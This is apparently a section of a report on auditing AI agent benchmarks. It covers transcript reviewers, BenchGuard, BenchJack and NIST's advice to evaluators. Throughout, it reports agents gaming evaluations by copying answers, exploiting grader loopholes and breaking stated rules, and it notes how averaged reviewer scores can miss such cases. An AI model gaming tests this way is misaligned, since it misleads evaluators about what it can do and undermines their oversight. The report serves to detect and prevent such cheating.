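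The judge makes mistakes too. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it found 29 of the 38 that had copied from a source and wrongly flagged two of the 12 in which the agent had derived the answer. If it erred at the same rates on all 494 passing runs, the true number of copied answers would be about 406, or 82%.

In the other three labelled runs, the model had recalled the answer from training without using tools. Shao and colleagues treat these runs as outside the method's scope. A transcript may show no sign that an answer was remembered, so reading transcripts is a weak check for training contamination.

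Auditors often can't calculate the size of the gap, because they would need a score for the same task without the shortcut. Without that score, they can say that a pass was misleading but not how much it changed the result. The saved records can also be incomplete or wrong, like the airline transcripts in HAL's archive that recorded the grader's actions as the agents' own.

### Reading at a larger scale

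CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three AI reviewers checked each transcript because there were too many for people to read. The reviewers received a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new. They also saw the grader's verdict and information about the intended solution, such as the original fix for a SWE-bench task. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

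Averaging reviewers' ratings reduces false alarms, but it can discard a case that only one reviewer noticed. If one reviewer gives a rating of 9 and the other two give 2, the average is 4.3 and the case isn't counted. This is one reason to read CAISI's rates as minimums.

Reviewers who read one transcript at a time can also miss patterns that span several of them. The Meerkat audit searched whole collections of transcripts and found 16 cheated passes on Cybench. It also found agents whose own harness had supplied answers. In a single transcript, such an answer may look like part of the agent's ordinary instructions, but it stands out when the same harness supplies answers to many tasks. The agent may have done nothing wrong, since the harness's developer put the answers there, and neither a better task nor a better grader would prevent that.

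Some audits don't need a model reviewer. Sediqin and colleagues rerun the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, and found that some passes scored zero the second time. They also trace where each value in an answer came from, check the agent's closing claim against the result, and repeat the task. On Terminal-Bench, only 42.2% of 180 recorded passes cleared all four checks, and the others failed mainly because results changed between runs. A pass that fails these checks may still be deserved, because the grader may be impossible to rerun offline, or the agent may have solved the task in that run but not in others.

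### Correct work that fails

All of these audits mainly look for passes that an agent didn't earn. False fails and impossible tasks get much less attention, although they caused most of the trouble in OSWorld and much of it in SWE-bench Verified.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which is designed to find defects in benchmark tasks. A language model reads a task's instruction, reference solution, grading program and environment, and looks for contradictions. No agent has to attempt the task. BenchGuard's list of 14 kinds of defect includes tasks that nobody can complete with the information provided, missing software, and graders that reject valid alternatives.

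The ScienceAgentBench team confirmed 12 defects that BenchGuard had found in the benchmark, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One instruction named a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. Another told agents to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched for the drugs' ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instruction exactly would fail. Nine experts had reviewed the benchmark and missed both faults.

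Those 12 confirmations show that BenchGuard finds real defects, but not how many it misses. To measure this, Tu and colleagues used 50 biology tasks from BIXBench in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. Five language models together identified 20 of them, or 83.3%, at a total cost of less than $15. The best single model identified 13. Requiring at least three of the five models to agree would have reduced the total to 11, so the 83.3% depends on counting a fault even if only one model found it.

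The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks for people to check, and many were duplicates or minor concerns. In under an hour, Tu and colleagues sorted through the findings that didn't match the experts' corrections and found five more groups of likely inconsistencies. In one, the reference solution left out two samples, but the instruction didn't mention this. An agent that kept all the samples, as instructed, could get a different answer and fail. All five models had flagged this problem, which the experts had missed.

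BenchGuard therefore covers both false fails and impossible tasks, but so far mainly in scientific programming. Tu and colleagues leave to future work benchmarks for web browsing (such as WebArena), desktop software (OSWorld), interactive tool use (τ-bench) and repairs to code repositories (SWE-bench). Reading the instruction and the grader also wouldn't reveal that a live website had changed.

Transcripts can fill part of this gap if reviewers look for more than cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review that also checked 6,390 transcripts for refusals and faulty tool use. An agent that declines a task or can't get a tool to work may fail despite having the ability being tested. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends using AI to review transcripts for measurement problems in general,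 particularly as agents take on longer tasks.

### Which audit finds which fault

The table compares the methods on the four faults from the first section. Shortcuts and impossible tasks break task validity, while false passes and false fails break outcome validity.

| Method | Shortcuts | Impossible tasks | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 checklist | If the reviewer inspects the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
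| BenchJack's checklist | Yes | No | Yes | Only a few, such as number formats |
| BenchJack | If it can build an exploit | No | If it can build an exploit | No |
| HackDetect | If an agent used them | Occasionally | If they appear in the records | Occasionally |
| CAISI's transcript review | If an agent used them | Not its aim | If they came from cheating | Not its aim |
| Checks by Sediqin and colleagues | Some | No | Yes | Some |
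| BenchGuard | Some | Yes | Some | Yes |

The 2025 checklist nominally covers the most faults, but an item reveals a fault only if the reviewer examines the right thing. BenchJack provides stronger evidence about fewer faults. A designer could sensibly use both BenchJack and BenchGuard before release, because BenchJack looks for ways to pass without doing the work and BenchGuard looks for reasons good work might fail. Neither can detect what a particular agent later does or what a particular evaluator's installation exposes, so evaluators still need to review transcripts once testing begins.

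### How one flaw can change a ranking

Agents exploit flaws at different rates, so a flaw can distort rankings as well as inflate scores. In the AI Security Institute's security tests, the model that tried to cheat most often did so almost twice as often as the one that tried least. Sediqin and colleagues found that all five agent configurations passed some of their professional tasks with no traceable computation, at rates that varied tenfold. A missing trace is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

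A simple calculation shows what such differences could do to a benchmark with a flaw that affects every task. Suppose an agent can solve a share *p* of the tasks, and cheats successfully on a share *c* of the ones it can't solve. Its score is

p + c(1 − p).

A hypothetical agent that can solve 60% of the tasks and cheats successfully on 1% of the others would score 60.4%. Another that can solve only 40% but cheats successfully on half of the others would score 70% and rank higher. Real effects may be much smaller, but such a reversal is realistic, since closing the leaks in SWE-bench Multilingual moved Cursor's model from ninth place to last.

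As with BIRD, no single correction can fix such a ranking. An evaluator has to remove the flaw and rerun the agents, or review each agent's transcripts separately.

### NIST's advice to evaluators

Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review transcripts for cheating, using AI tools to help people cover more of them. To prevent cheating, they recommend closing loopholes in the tasks and stating clear rules in the instructions. They also recommend that the field agree on what agents may use in each benchmark.

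Evaluators should close loopholes before adding rules, since some agents in Dreadnode's Cybench experiment broke even the most severe rules. Rules still help when evaluators can't close a loophole, and they give reviewers a clearer definition of a violation.

NIST also encourages evaluators to share their transcripts. Publishing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks lets outsiders look for problems while keeping the other tasks private. Evaluators who can't publish any, perhaps for commercial reasons, can still describe the configuration they used and how they checked for cheating.

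Scores from different evaluators would be easier to compare if the evaluators agreed on what agents may use. On Cybench, for example, they would have to decide whether agents get web access, because an agent with access is taking a different test from an agent without it, even if both scores are reported under the same name.
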